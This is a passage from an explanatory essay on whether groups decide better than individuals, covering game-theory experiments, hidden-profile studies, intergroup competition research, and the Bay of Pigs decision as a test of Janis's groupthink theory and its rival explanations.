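The same pattern of faster learning appears in the number-guessing game, which economists call a beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, their average should be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone else reasons that far and picks 33, the best guess is 22, and another step of reasoning lowers it to about 15. If every player keeps reasoning this way and expects the others to do the same, they all choose zero.

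Choosing zero usually loses, though, because the other players rarely go that far. To win, a player must correctly judge how many steps of reasoning the others will take. *The Decision Maker Matters* (Kocher and Sutter, 2005) compared individuals with small groups and found that groups learned faster, though they were not smarter decision makers in themselves. When groups competed against individuals, the groups earned significantly more.

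*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews this and later versions of the game. Groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, and groups chose lower ones in the next three. Larger groups moved toward zero faster than smaller ones. When people could choose whether to join a group, the less able were more likely to join, yet the groups still learned faster, so it is hard to argue that groups win only because they attract better players. An advantage that starts in the second round is of little use to rulers making a decision they will face only once.

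### Rational, selfish and sometimes worse off

Two reviews published in 2012 reached similar conclusions about games in general. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter found that groups were more likely than individuals to follow the standard predictions of game theory, while individuals were more influenced by biases, limited reasoning and social considerations. Kugler and colleagues found that groups usually behaved more like a rational, selfish player than individuals did.

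Rationality and selfishness are different, and in some games selfishness makes everyone poorer. In the trust game, the first player has $10 and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second player returns as much as he likes. If she sends everything, they have $30 to share. But a purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing, and they have only $10 between them.

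Groups tend to come closer to this bleak outcome than individuals do, but the evidence is mixed. Charness and Sutter (see *Suggested further reading*) describe one experiment in which groups sent about as much as individuals but returned significantly less, and another in which groups sent significantly less but returned only slightly less.

Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans ran an experiment on shared resources that separates good reasoning from selfishness more clearly. According to Kugler and colleagues, groups were less shortsighted than individuals about using up a resource they had to themselves, but competed more fiercely than individuals when several users could draw on the same resource. A ruling group might manage its own treasury well and still help to empty a fishery it shares with its neighbors.

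Better reasoning helps everyone when the players' interests coincide. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter found that teams coordinated more efficiently and earned more than individuals in six games where players did best by coordinating their choices. Auction experiments are harder to interpret, because groups overbid more than individuals in some and less in others.

### When each member holds part of the answer

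In the puzzles and games above, every member of the group sees the same cards or payoff table, but members of a cabinet usually know different things. For example, three ministers might have to choose between a northern and a southern site for a naval base, where all the relevant facts are equally important. The southern site has four advantages, and every minister knows all four. The northern site has six, but each minister knows only two, which the others don't know.

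Each minister therefore arrives with four reasons to choose the south and two to choose the north. If they vote immediately, the south wins unanimously. But if they first pooled what they know, they would count six reasons for the north and four for the south. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem in which members can identify the best option only by combining their separate knowledge. Each minister in the example votes reasonably and without bias, given what he knows.

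Discussion is unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose each minister has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to only one minister has a 30 percent chance of coming up. A fact known to all three comes up unless they all leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. This is the same formula as truth-wins, but here it works against the group because the facts most likely to come up are the ones everyone already knows.

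After the meeting, each minister has his own two reasons for the north and has heard, on average, 1.2 of his colleagues' four. That makes 3.2 reasons for the north against four for the south, so he will probably still vote for the wrong site. In this example, the ministers would need to mention more than half of the reasons known to only one of them before the average minister had more reasons for the north than for the south.

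*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment in which groups of four students chose among imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the facts among the members so that his strengths were hard to see, only about 18 percent did.

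Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew. Groups that mentioned more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups talked in person or through a computer.

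Groups repeat shared information partly because more members know it, but also because people like hearing what they already know. Kugler and colleagues report that groups treat shared information as more important, and that members seem more competent to the others when they mention it. A minister who raises an unfamiliar fact has to persuade his colleagues that it is true and that it matters, perhaps while appearing to obstruct a decision they all support. He therefore has more reason to repeat familiar points, especially if his position depends on his colleagues' good opinion.

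Mr. A's three friends could talk themselves into the wrong choice in the same way if each knew only some of the best reasons for him to stay.

### When groups magnify a shared mistake

Sometimes the members have the same facts and make the same mistake. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no general rule about whether individuals or groups are more biased. They argue that the answer depends on how common the mistake is and on how the group turns its members' opinions into a decision.

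A group can make a mistake much more or much less often than an individual, depending on how common the mistake is and how the group decides. Suppose each of five people has a 70 percent chance of making a certain mistake, independently of the others. If the majority decides, the group makes it 84 percent of the time. If each person's chance is only 30 percent, a majority vote lowers the group's error rate to 16 percent. Even when each person's chance is 70 percent, the group can do better than an individual if any member who avoids the mistake can convince everyone else. The group then errs only when all five do, which happens about 17 percent of the time.

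A small bias can also have a surprisingly large effect when the evidence is finely balanced. Suppose five judges are trying a general for treason, and an irrelevant rumor raises each judge's chance of voting to convict by 10 percentage points. If the chance was 45 percent without the rumor, a majority would have convicted him 41 percent of the time, and the rumor raises this to 59 percent. The group has nearly doubled the bias. But if the evidence was already strong enough to give each judge an 85 percent chance of voting to convict, the majority would have convicted him 97 percent of the time anyway, and the rumor makes little difference. (Real judges who read the same newspapers would not err independently, which would bring the group's behavior closer to that of one person.)

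The experimental results are mixed. In the studies that Kugler and colleagues review, discussion reduced overconfidence by 24 percent, and groups were less likely than individuals to think, after learning an outcome, that they would have predicted it. But groups were more likely to keep putting money into a failing project and were more easily swayed by a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better.

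Groups do better than individuals on a question about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85 percent of individuals made this mistake, and pairs and groups of three make it less often, according to *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) on the economics blog Conversable Economist. One member can explain the error in a sentence. It is much harder to prove that a struggling project won't recover, and most colleagues probably see the money already spent as a good reason to continue.

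Deferring to whoever seems surest is risky. According to research quoted in MindBlog's *Further work on when two heads are better or worse than one* (2012), people's confidence reflects how widely others share their answer, not how accurate it is. When most people were wrong, relying on the more confident of two people led to worse decisions than relying on the better individual. People who hold a popular misconception therefore have an advantage in a meeting beyond their numbers, because they will tend to sound certain.

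### The problems rulers usually face

Few of a ruling group's decisions resemble the selection task. Nobody can prove to a cabinet that an enemy will back down or that a famine will lead to a revolt. Kugler and colleagues call such questions judgmental tasks, which have no clear standard of success even afterward. The relevant facts are also scattered among generals, diplomats and finance officials, as in a hidden profile. Most such decisions seem likely to expose a group's weaknesses more than its strengths.

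There are exceptions, and large decisions often contain smaller questions that someone can settle. A naval officer with a chart can show that a harbor is too shallow for the fleet, whatever the cabinet thinks of the war. Deterring an enemy also resembles the signaling game in one way, since a government may have to give something up to prove that it is strong. But Cooper and Kagel's students were shown their rival's payoffs and saw the results after every round. A committee that sets interest rates gets some of this practice because it faces similar choices several times a year, while a cabinet seldom faces the same decision about war twice.

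A member who can prove the answer helps the group only if he is willing to speak. In a later review, Moshman accepts that groups can be less rational than their members and stresses that good collective reasoning requires respect for reasons and for persons. In the earlier group of five, each member has a 20 percent chance of finding the answer, which gives the group a 67 percent chance of success. If fear silences half of those who find it, each member has only a 10 percent chance of both finding the answer and saying so, and the group's chance falls to 41 percent.

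## Experiments in which groups face other groups

Cabinets and party factions usually deal with rivals that are also groups. Even groups that reason well can compete fiercely, as they did in the shared-resource experiment. From the 1980s, the American psychologists Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues compared how groups treat other groups with how individuals treat each other, and found that groups were usually much more competitive. John Thibaut, a colleague, named this the discontinuity effect because the hostility between groups contrasts so sharply with the friendliness of the people in them.

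Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between cooperating (X) and competing (Y) without knowing the other's choice. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used these payoffs:

| | Rival chooses X | Rival chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses X | 60 each | Player 20, rival 80 |
| Player chooses Y | Player 80, rival 20 | 40 each |

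A player earns 20 more by choosing Y, whatever the rival does. But if both choose Y, they get 40 each, instead of the 60 each they would get if both chose X.

In *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, Takemura and Yuki repeated Insko's standard experiment, keeping the payoffs in the same proportions. In the version for individuals, two strangers sit in separate rooms and study the payoffs for 20 seconds. They then meet at a table for 15 seconds, where they can make promises but needn't keep them, and return to their rooms to choose. In the group version, each room holds three people. They confer, send one member to the table, and then have 20 seconds to agree on a choice. A group's payoffs are three times as large, so each member earns what an individual would. Both versions last ten rounds, though the players expect more.

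In the earlier American experiments that Takemura and Yuki compare, individuals competed 15 percent of the time on average and groups 51 percent. The gap ranged from 19 to 47 percentage points. With the payoffs in the table, those averages would leave an individual with 57 per round and a group member with about 50. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003), the largest summary of the evidence, combined 130 comparisons and also found that groups were generally more competitive. *Competition and cooperation between groups and between individuals* (Drenan, Chase and colleagues) reports an early experiment in which even groups of two competed with each other more than individuals did.

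Most of the players were American students, but researchers have also found the effect in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan. Takemura and Yuki thought it might be stronger in Japan if, as many psychologists believed, the Japanese put more weight on loyalty to their group. In their experiment with 160 students, groups competed 50 percent of the time and individuals 26 percent. This gap of 24 points was smaller than in most of the American experiments. The rate for groups was almost exactly the American average, and the gap was smaller because Japanese individuals competed more than American individuals did, perhaps out of greater wariness of strangers.

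### Distrust of groups

A player can choose Y out of fear, to avoid ending up with 20, or out of greed, to get 80 instead of 60. In the basic game, both motives lead to the same choice. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues added a third choice, so that players who distrusted their rival could stop cooperating without competing. They also varied how trustworthy the rival seemed. The rival's apparent trustworthiness affected how often both individuals and groups cooperated, but had no significant effect on how often they competed. So distrust seems to explain withheld cooperation better than it explains attempts to exploit a rival.

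Another approach is to change one side at a time. If people fear groups, they should compete more against a group even when they are alone, and if being in a group makes them greedy, they should compete more when they have colleagues, even against a lone rival. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* describes an experiment in which a majority vote bound the three people on one side, on both sides or on neither. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, review earlier experiments that varied the two sides separately and report that competition was highest between two groups, lowest between two individuals and in between for mixed pairings. Fear and greed therefore both seem to contribute.

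### Support, anonymity and loyalty

Group members can also encourage one another to be selfish. To test how this happens, Morgan and Tindale asked the members of three-person groups for their individual choices before they conferred. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports that groups competed 91 percent of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two wanted to cooperate.

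This asymmetry can make a group much more competitive than its members. Suppose each of three people independently has a 30 percent chance of wanting to compete. If they took a majority vote, the group would compete only 22 percent of the time. But if discussion worked as it did for Morgan and Tindale, and unanimous groups always did what their members wanted, the group would compete 43 percent of the time, a choice shift in the opposite direction from the vote's.

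Mutual support may explain why two competitive members usually prevail, but not why a single one so often persuades two cooperative colleagues. His argument is easy to demonstrate because Y pays more whatever the rival does, so he can convince the others much as someone who has solved a puzzle can show them the answer. His success fits the finding by Kugler and colleagues that groups behave more like the rational, selfish players of game theory than individuals do. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart suggest instead that members share a norm of favoring their own side, which gives arguments for competing extra weight.

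An experiment at the University of Southampton tested the norm with 236 female students. Each student talked to a rival by video for a minute and then chose for herself. Some were on their own, while others belonged to groups of three that would split their earnings. Half the students expected to meet the two people on their side afterward to discuss their decisions, and the rest expected to leave separately.

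Among students who did not expect to meet the others on their side, group members competed 26 percent of the time and individuals 17 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who did, group members competed 50 percent of the time and individuals 14 percent. Expecting a meeting made people more competitive only when the others shared the earnings. Group members were also more likely than individuals to think the others wanted them to compete, and this belief predicted their choices only when they expected a meeting.

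The result counts against the idea that people compete in groups because they can hide among the other members, since members whose choices stayed private were less competitive than the others. But the experiment tested the effect of hiding choices from colleagues and not from a rival. If a rival can't tell who in a cabinet voted to break a promise, each member has less to fear from breaking it.

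Some of the effect occurs without discussion. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, students played a single round without talking. Some thought they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. When the two sides had equal power, 69 percent of these students competed, compared with 43 percent of those who thought they were playing as individuals. Since nobody conferred, better joint reasoning can't explain the difference. Those who thought they were in a group reported a stronger wish to earn more than the other side, which statistically accounted for part of the effect. However, students gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

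### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

The 2003 meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues found a smaller gap when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate the player's moves. Suppose such an opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 600. One who always competes earns 80 in the first round and 40 in each of the other nine, for a total of 440. Competing earns more at first but less overall, so a player who thinks ahead has a reason to cooperate.

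Repetition alone isn't enough to make groups as cooperative as individuals, though. The Japanese groups played ten rounds and expected to play more, but they were more competitive than individuals in every round. If two groups start out suspicious of each other, they may never discover that each would have returned the other's cooperation.

The gap is also smaller when the conflict of interest is mild. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, tested two games in which players do best by coordinating but each prefers a different arrangement. Two allied governments face a similar problem if both want a summit and each wants to host it. Individuals and groups both solved these games by taking turns, and groups were not significantly more competitive than individuals. Group members still saw the two groups as separate,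 so a sense of "us" and "them" does not by itself make groups more competitive.

According to the meta-analysis, the gap between groups and individuals is also smaller when group members choose separately rather than jointly, and larger when participants can communicate freely. Communication may widen the gap because it reduces competition more among individuals than among groups. In Wildschut and Insko's study, which allowed no conversation, 43 percent of individuals competed when both sides had equal power, far more than in the experiments where individuals met at a table. Groups also competed less in those experiments, but by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough, because the experiments also differed in the number of rounds and in how groups made their choices.

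*Competition between Individuals and Groups* (Lodewijkx, Wildschut and colleagues, 1999) proposes that groups are adaptive and not simply competitive. The results with reciprocating opponents are consistent with this, since groups became more like individuals when competing stopped benefiting them. But the Japanese groups never learned to cooperate consistently, although they could have earned more by doing so.

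### When competing is the safe choice

A group can compete without taking a risk. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns a group 60 if its rival cooperates and 20 if the rival competes, while competing earns 80 or 40. Competing therefore earns more whatever the rival does. Cooperating is the risky choice, because the rival may take advantage.

Swapping the 20 and the 40 in the table turns the game into Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Choosing X now earns 60 or 40, while choosing Y earns 80 if the rival gives way but only 20 if both compete, so competing is now the riskier choice. Wolf and colleagues found that groups were more competitive than individuals in Chicken too, so groups will sometimes take a risk to get ahead of a rival. But the difference between groups and individuals disappeared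 in a version where mutual competition was especially costly. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will avoid war because both would be ruined.

Fear can also make an attack look like the cautious choice. Mifune and colleagues studied this with 399 Japanese students in a game where either side could strike first by pressing a button. Everyone started with 500 yen and kept it all if nobody struck. A successful strike cost each attacker 100 yen and each victim 400, and if both sides pressed the button, only the faster strike counted. The only reason to strike was fear that the other side would. If both sides are equally fast, striking loses less money on average than holding back only when the other side is more than 40 percent likely to strike.

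About 40 percent of individuals struck when facing another individual, and groups facing groups struck at almost the same rate. Individuals did not strike significantly more often at groups than at other individuals, as they would have if people simply feared groups. But groups of three struck at lone individuals about twice as often, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that a group had more to lose, since one person's strike would cost its members 1,200 yen in total, or that groups wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic. Under either explanation, the groups may have been more aggressive out of caution.

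### From student groups to governments

Experiments usually compare two groups with two individuals, which doesn't quite match the position of rulers. A dictator who decides alone still acts for a country, and his rival is usually another government. The experiments closest to his position have a leader choose for a group. Pinter, Insko and colleagues, in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals playing for themselves, and more than leaders who did not have to answer to anyone. So whether a ruler has to answer to his own side may matter as much as whether he shares the decision.

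Wildschut and Insko report that people prone to guilt compete less as individuals, but compete more on behalf of a group when something draws their attention to its welfare. A conscientious minister who would never cheat a neighbor may therefore feel obliged to cheat a foreign government for his country's sake.

Governments also tend to be unequal in power. Wildschut and Insko varied how much each side controlled its own earnings or the other side's, and found that 80 percent of stronger players competed, compared with 65 percent of weaker ones. The stronger side was more competitive whether it was an individual or a group. When the stronger side had more control over its rival's earnings, 84 percent of strong individuals and 87 percent of strong groups competed. So many individuals competed that groups could hardly compete more. Wildschut and Insko found no significant evidence that unequal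 power changed the size of the discontinuity effect, though they could have missed a small change.

Diplomacy might reduce the effect, because diplomats may negotiate for months with people they have known for years, and their governments can retaliate later if someone cheats. Students who meet at a table for 15 seconds can't verify the other side's promises. But diplomats also answer to a government at home. In bargaining experiments that Wildschut, van Horen and Hart describe, representatives who had to justify themselves to their own side made fewer concessions, argued more aggressively and were less likely to reach agreement. In another experiment, accountability made strongly collectivist representatives more cooperative, so its effect may depend on what people think their own side expects.

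Higher stakes could restrain governments, as the prospect of heavy losses from conflict restrained the groups playing Chicken. Those players could read in a table how much they would lose if both sides competed. Governments, party factions and companies racing to develop AI have to estimate their losses, and may disagree about them. If a cabinet thinks a war would be short and do little damage, it may treat a game of Chicken as a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that attacking is the safe choice.

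## The Bay of Pigs and the theory of groupthink

On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had armed and trained them, and Castro's forces defeated them in three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the landing after weeks of meetings with his advisers. The American psychologist Irving Janis later made those meetings the best-known example of groupthink, in which a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops evaluating its options properly.

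Only Kennedy could commit the government, so he was a leader with advisers rather than a member of a committee of equals. The relevant question is whether his advisers made him bolder than he would have been without them. This is easier to check here than for most similar decisions because several of them wrote down their views before the landing.

### An inherited plan

President Eisenhower authorized a covert program against Castro in 1960. The program's first budget was $4.4 million, and its cost had reached $45 million by the time of the invasion, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The plan had grown from training and infiltrating guerrillas to a seaborne landing. On his last full day in office, Eisenhower advised Kennedy to continue the effort and speed it up, according to the State Department's *Summary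 of Print Volume X*, an official digest of its records on Cuba.

The CIA first proposed to land about 1,000 exiles near Trinidad, a town on the south coast. If they lost the beach, they could retreat into the Escambray mountains and join the guerrillas there. On February 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, gave this plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" (*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). But they warned that without a popular uprising or reinforcements, Castro's army could eventually retake the beach. Castro had 32,000 soldiers and police and a militia of at least 200,000. The chiefs knew about the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports.

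According to the journalist Peter Wyden's later history of the invasion, General David Gray, who led the assessment, took "fair" to mean about a 30 percent chance. The memorandum gave no figure, so a reader could easily have thought the odds were better than even.

Kennedy liked the escape route but thought the landing would look too obviously American. On March 11 he told the CIA to find something quieter, and four days later it proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles west of Trinidad. The plan, code-named Zapata, included an airstrip, so that bombers based in Nicaragua could appear to fly from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs called it feasible but thought Trinidad had better prospects. They noted that Cubans who wanted to help the invaders might have trouble reaching the remote site.

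The move also put the mountains out of reach. On March 29 Kennedy asked whether the exiles could still become guerrillas if the landing failed. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the project, told him that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet General Maxwell Taylor, who investigated the failure at Kennedy's request, found that belief in the escape route had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the landing. Perhaps Kennedy misunderstood Bissell's answer, or the others never heard it.

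### From the April 4 meeting to the beach

The need for secrecy limited what the American navy could do. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)* (1961) ordered American destroyers to stay at least 20 miles from the landing area. If the destroyers had to fight to protect the exiles' ships on the way, they were to turn those ships back and the landing would be called off.

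Kennedy reviewed the plan with his advisers on the evening of April 4. According to Gray's notes on the meeting, Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, spoke against it. Kennedy said he would prefer to slip the exiles into Cuba in units of 200 to 250 and build up from there. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the project's military planner, objected that Castro would destroy such small groups one by one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara approved of it in general, as did Adolf Berle and Thomas Mann, two specialists on Latin America.

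Gray wrote these notes five weeks later, after the invasion had failed, and other records describe Rusk differently. According to the State Department's summary, all the advisers at the meeting except Fulbright supported the plan. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the April 6 meeting records that Rusk told Kennedy the plan was as good as anyone could devise. On May 1 he told senators that Kennedy had acted on the "unanimous" recommendation of his senior advisers, according to the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961).

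The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, had doubts from the start. In his February *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, he warned that the whole world would blame the United States for an invasion, but conceded that Kennedy might have to go ahead. After the April 4 meeting, Kennedy asked him what he thought. Schlesinger replied in writing the next day that he opposed a landing but favored continuing to slip exiles quietly into Cuba. He predicted that the war would drag on, and that fear of a humiliating defeat could lead the government, step by step, to send in the Marines. Even so, he found the choice close, and wrote that the risks of invading "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off.

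By April 10 Schlesinger was advising Kennedy on how to limit the damage. If the government had to lie, he wrote, subordinate officials should do it. He also saw merit in Rusk's suggestion that someone other than Kennedy make the final decision, so that someone else could be blamed if things went badly wrong.

Kennedy kept the right to cancel the landing until the day before. On April 12 he announced that American forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions. Two days later, according to Bissell's memoirs, Kennedy asked for a "minimal" first air strike, and Bissell cut it from 16 aircraft to 8. The strike left part of Castro's air force intact. The exiles planned another strike for dawn on April 17, but Kennedy postponed it on Rusk's advice until they held the airstrip, and it never took place. Rusk offered to let Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, argue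 the point with the president directly, but they declined.

On the first morning, Castro's planes destroyed two supply ships, one of which carried ten days' reserve ammunition, and the other ships fled. The exiles ran out of ammunition and surrendered on the afternoon of April 19. More than 100 of them had died, and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200. In the State Department's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961), Taylor's group called the cancellation of the dawn strike probably the most serious limit on the exiles' air force. The group also criticized senior officials for directing the operation through improvised meetings, where they had no written plans to examine and kept no record of their decisions.

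### Janis's explanation

In *Groupthink*, Janis blamed the Bay of Pigs decision on the way Kennedy's advisers behaved together. He rejected the idea that they were stupid, since they included some of the most capable people in Washington.

Janis starts with a group whose members like and respect one another. He argues that this closeness is often harmless but becomes dangerous if the group hears few outside opinions, if the leader shows early on which option he prefers, or if a crisis puts everyone under stress with little hope of finding a better plan. Members then try to protect the group's unity. They soften their criticism, even in their own thoughts, and the group develops some or all of eight symptoms. As a result, it appraises its options badly. It considers only one or two, ignores experts who might disagree, and makes no plans for setbacks.

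Janis distinguishes this process from fear. He expects people who feel accepted by a group to worry less about punishment for speaking out. They hold back because they have come to believe that any plan their colleagues support must be sound, and they may not notice that they are suppressing a doubt.

The table sets Janis's evidence for each symptom beside other evidence about the same decision.

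| Symptom | Janis's evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group thought it could hide America's role | Kennedy accepted on April 6 that people would accuse the United States |
| Rationalizing away warnings | His examples come from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor | Officials still counted on the mountains after the landing site moved |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Kennedy changed the subject after Fulbright spoke | Schlesinger warned Kennedy in writing that an invasion would violate treaties |
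| Stereotypes of the enemy | No adviser questioned the CIA's low opinion of Castro's forces | The Joint Chiefs warned that Castro's army could retake the beach |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt immediately | Hawkins rebutted Kennedy's own proposal on April 4 |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger raised only a few timid questions in meetings | He gave Kennedy his objections in writing |
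| Illusion of unanimity | Schlesinger recalled an atmosphere of "assumed consensus" | Rusk told senators that the advisers had been unanimous |
| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Rusk did not pass on three officials' objections | The CIA's inspector general found that its officials had misled the White House |

The evidence is good for self-censorship and false unanimity but much weaker for the illusion of invulnerability. Six days before the landing, Barnes advised Schlesinger on behalf of the CIA that reporters would treat anything short of a direct denial as an admission (*Memorandum From C. Tracy Barnes*, 1961). Officials this worried about their cover story can't have had complete faith in it.

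Even the self-censorship fits the theory less well than it first appears. Schlesinger knew that he disagreed, wrote to the president about it, and then kept quiet in front of his colleagues. By Janis's own distinction, such deliberate silence is not groupthink. Rusk's case may be closer, if he talked himself into the plan between April 4 and April 6. But he may have concluded that the president had already decided. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, gave Schlesinger that reason for dropping his objections.

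The objections also reached the president despite the silence in the meetings, through Schlesinger's memoranda and from Fulbright in person. But the silence made it harder for the skeptics to discover one another. On February 7, officials from the State and Defense Departments, the White House and the CIA had failed to agree on what to recommend, according to a National Security Archive chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. If Rusk and Schlesinger had argued openly against the landing in April, McNamara and Mann might have been less ready to approve it.

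### The missile crisis as a contrast

Janis wanted to show that much the same people could also decide well. His example was the missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy discussed his response with the Executive Committee, or ExCom, which included Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Robert Kennedy.

By then Kennedy had changed how his advisers worked. He asked members to consider the whole problem instead of speaking only for their own departments, and he invited outside experts. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk more freely. Smaller groups drafted rival plans for an air strike and a naval blockade, then criticized each other's drafts. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen had the job of challenging weak arguments, an early use of assigned critics.

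The president also secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians know much more about his early opinions than about those he held in 1961. On the first day he leaned strongly toward bombing the missiles. By the end of the week he had chosen the blockade, which was less likely to start a war immediately. This shift toward caution fits Janis's account, though Kennedy might also have calmed down without any meetings.

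The events of October 27 fit Janis's account less well. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to remove his missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Most of ExCom opposed this trade, but Kennedy was more willing to consider it. That evening he and a few advisers agreed that his brother should secretly promise the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. They did not tell the rest of ExCom. So on perhaps the most important point, Kennedy was more cautious than the group that Janis admired.

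In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper for the American Historical Association's annual meeting, Qureshi (2026) disputes that ExCom decided well. She argues that its members wrongly saw the missiles as part of a plot against West Berlin, when the Soviets were responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She adds that the White House punished dissent by smearing Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for favoring a peaceful settlement without a blockade. Both points weaken the contrast with 1961. But Stevenson, unlike Schlesinger in 1961, did argue his case to his colleagues, so punishing him may have discouraged dissent more in later meetings than in those of October 1962.

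The two decisions differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Researchers have since tested the theory statistically across many more crises.

### Too new to object

The political scientist Eric Stern thinks the trouble in 1961 was nearly the opposite of what Janis described. On April 4, Kennedy had been president for only eleven weeks, and his advisers did not yet know their roles, how much weight their opinions carried, or how safe it was to object. People in that position tend to look to the leader for cues and agree too early, which Stern calls newgroup syndrome.

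Schlesinger's uncertainty about his standing explains his silence better than groupthink does, which would attribute it to a wish to protect a cozy group of friends. In his memoirs, he wrote that it was one thing to speak frankly to the president in private, and another for a professor new to government to contradict the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs in an open meeting.

The lack of written plans and records also fits Stern's account. According to American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut*, Kennedy came to office determined to dismantle Eisenhower's formal staff system and work more spontaneously. His advisers therefore had no established procedures and little experience of working together. But Bissell and his colleagues had been preparing the operation for about a year, knew its details, and could answer a newcomer's question before anyone else had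 thought about it.

If closeness is the danger, a group's decisions should get worse as its members get to know one another, but they should get better if the danger is newness, as in Stern's theory. ExCom's performance in 1962 favors Stern, provided one accepts that it was better than the handling of the Bay of Pigs. But Kennedy had also been through a humiliating failure and changed his procedures, so the improvement doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

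### Political costs and the pressure to look tough

In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer reconsidered the case using documents and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He argued that Janis had exaggerated the advisers' wish to stay united, and that Kennedy had judged his options mainly by their political consequences, especially the danger to his own reputation.

Much of the record supports him. Canceling the invasion would have been embarrassing because the government would have had to do something with a small army of exiles. Bissell warned that they would be "angry, disillusioned and aggressive" and would talk to the press, according to the chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. Kennedy also feared being accused of throwing away the last good chance to remove Castro. But an open American attack would have caused outrage in Latin America and at the United Nations.

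Kennedy therefore looked for a landing that would avoid both embarrassments. He moved it to a remote swamp and weakened the air strikes. Each change made the invasion less visible and less likely to succeed. The final plan was politically cautious but militarily reckless, so neither "bold" nor "timid" fully describes it. The CIA's official historian called the need for deniability an "albatross" around the planners' necks. Kramer's account explains why Kennedy wanted a quiet invasion, but not why so few advisers told him in the meetings that it would probably fail.

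Another psychologist, Bertram Raven, proposed a different kind of group pressure in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998). He suggested that Kennedy's advisers, like President Nixon's during the Watergate scandal, developed a "runaway norm" in which each tried to outdo the others in toughness toward an enemy. This resembles the social-comparison theory of polarization.

Raven's idea of a runaway norm fits the days after the invasion better than the weeks before it. At a meeting on April 22, according to the State Department, Robert Kennedy attacked anyone who suggested going slowly, and the discussion turned to ways of harassing Castro. Before the landing, the president repeatedly reduced America's visible part in the plan, whereas a runaway norm should have made the plan steadily more aggressive. The norm may still have discouraged advisers from opposing the landing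 altogether, since Schlesinger worried that canceling it would look like a failure of nerve.

### Did the CIA expect the Marines?

It is also possible that the CIA's planners never expected the exiles to win alone and thought Kennedy would send American forces once he faced defeat, whatever he said beforehand. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later wrote in notes for an unpublished article that the planners had believed Kennedy would authorize whatever was necessary for success in a real crisis.

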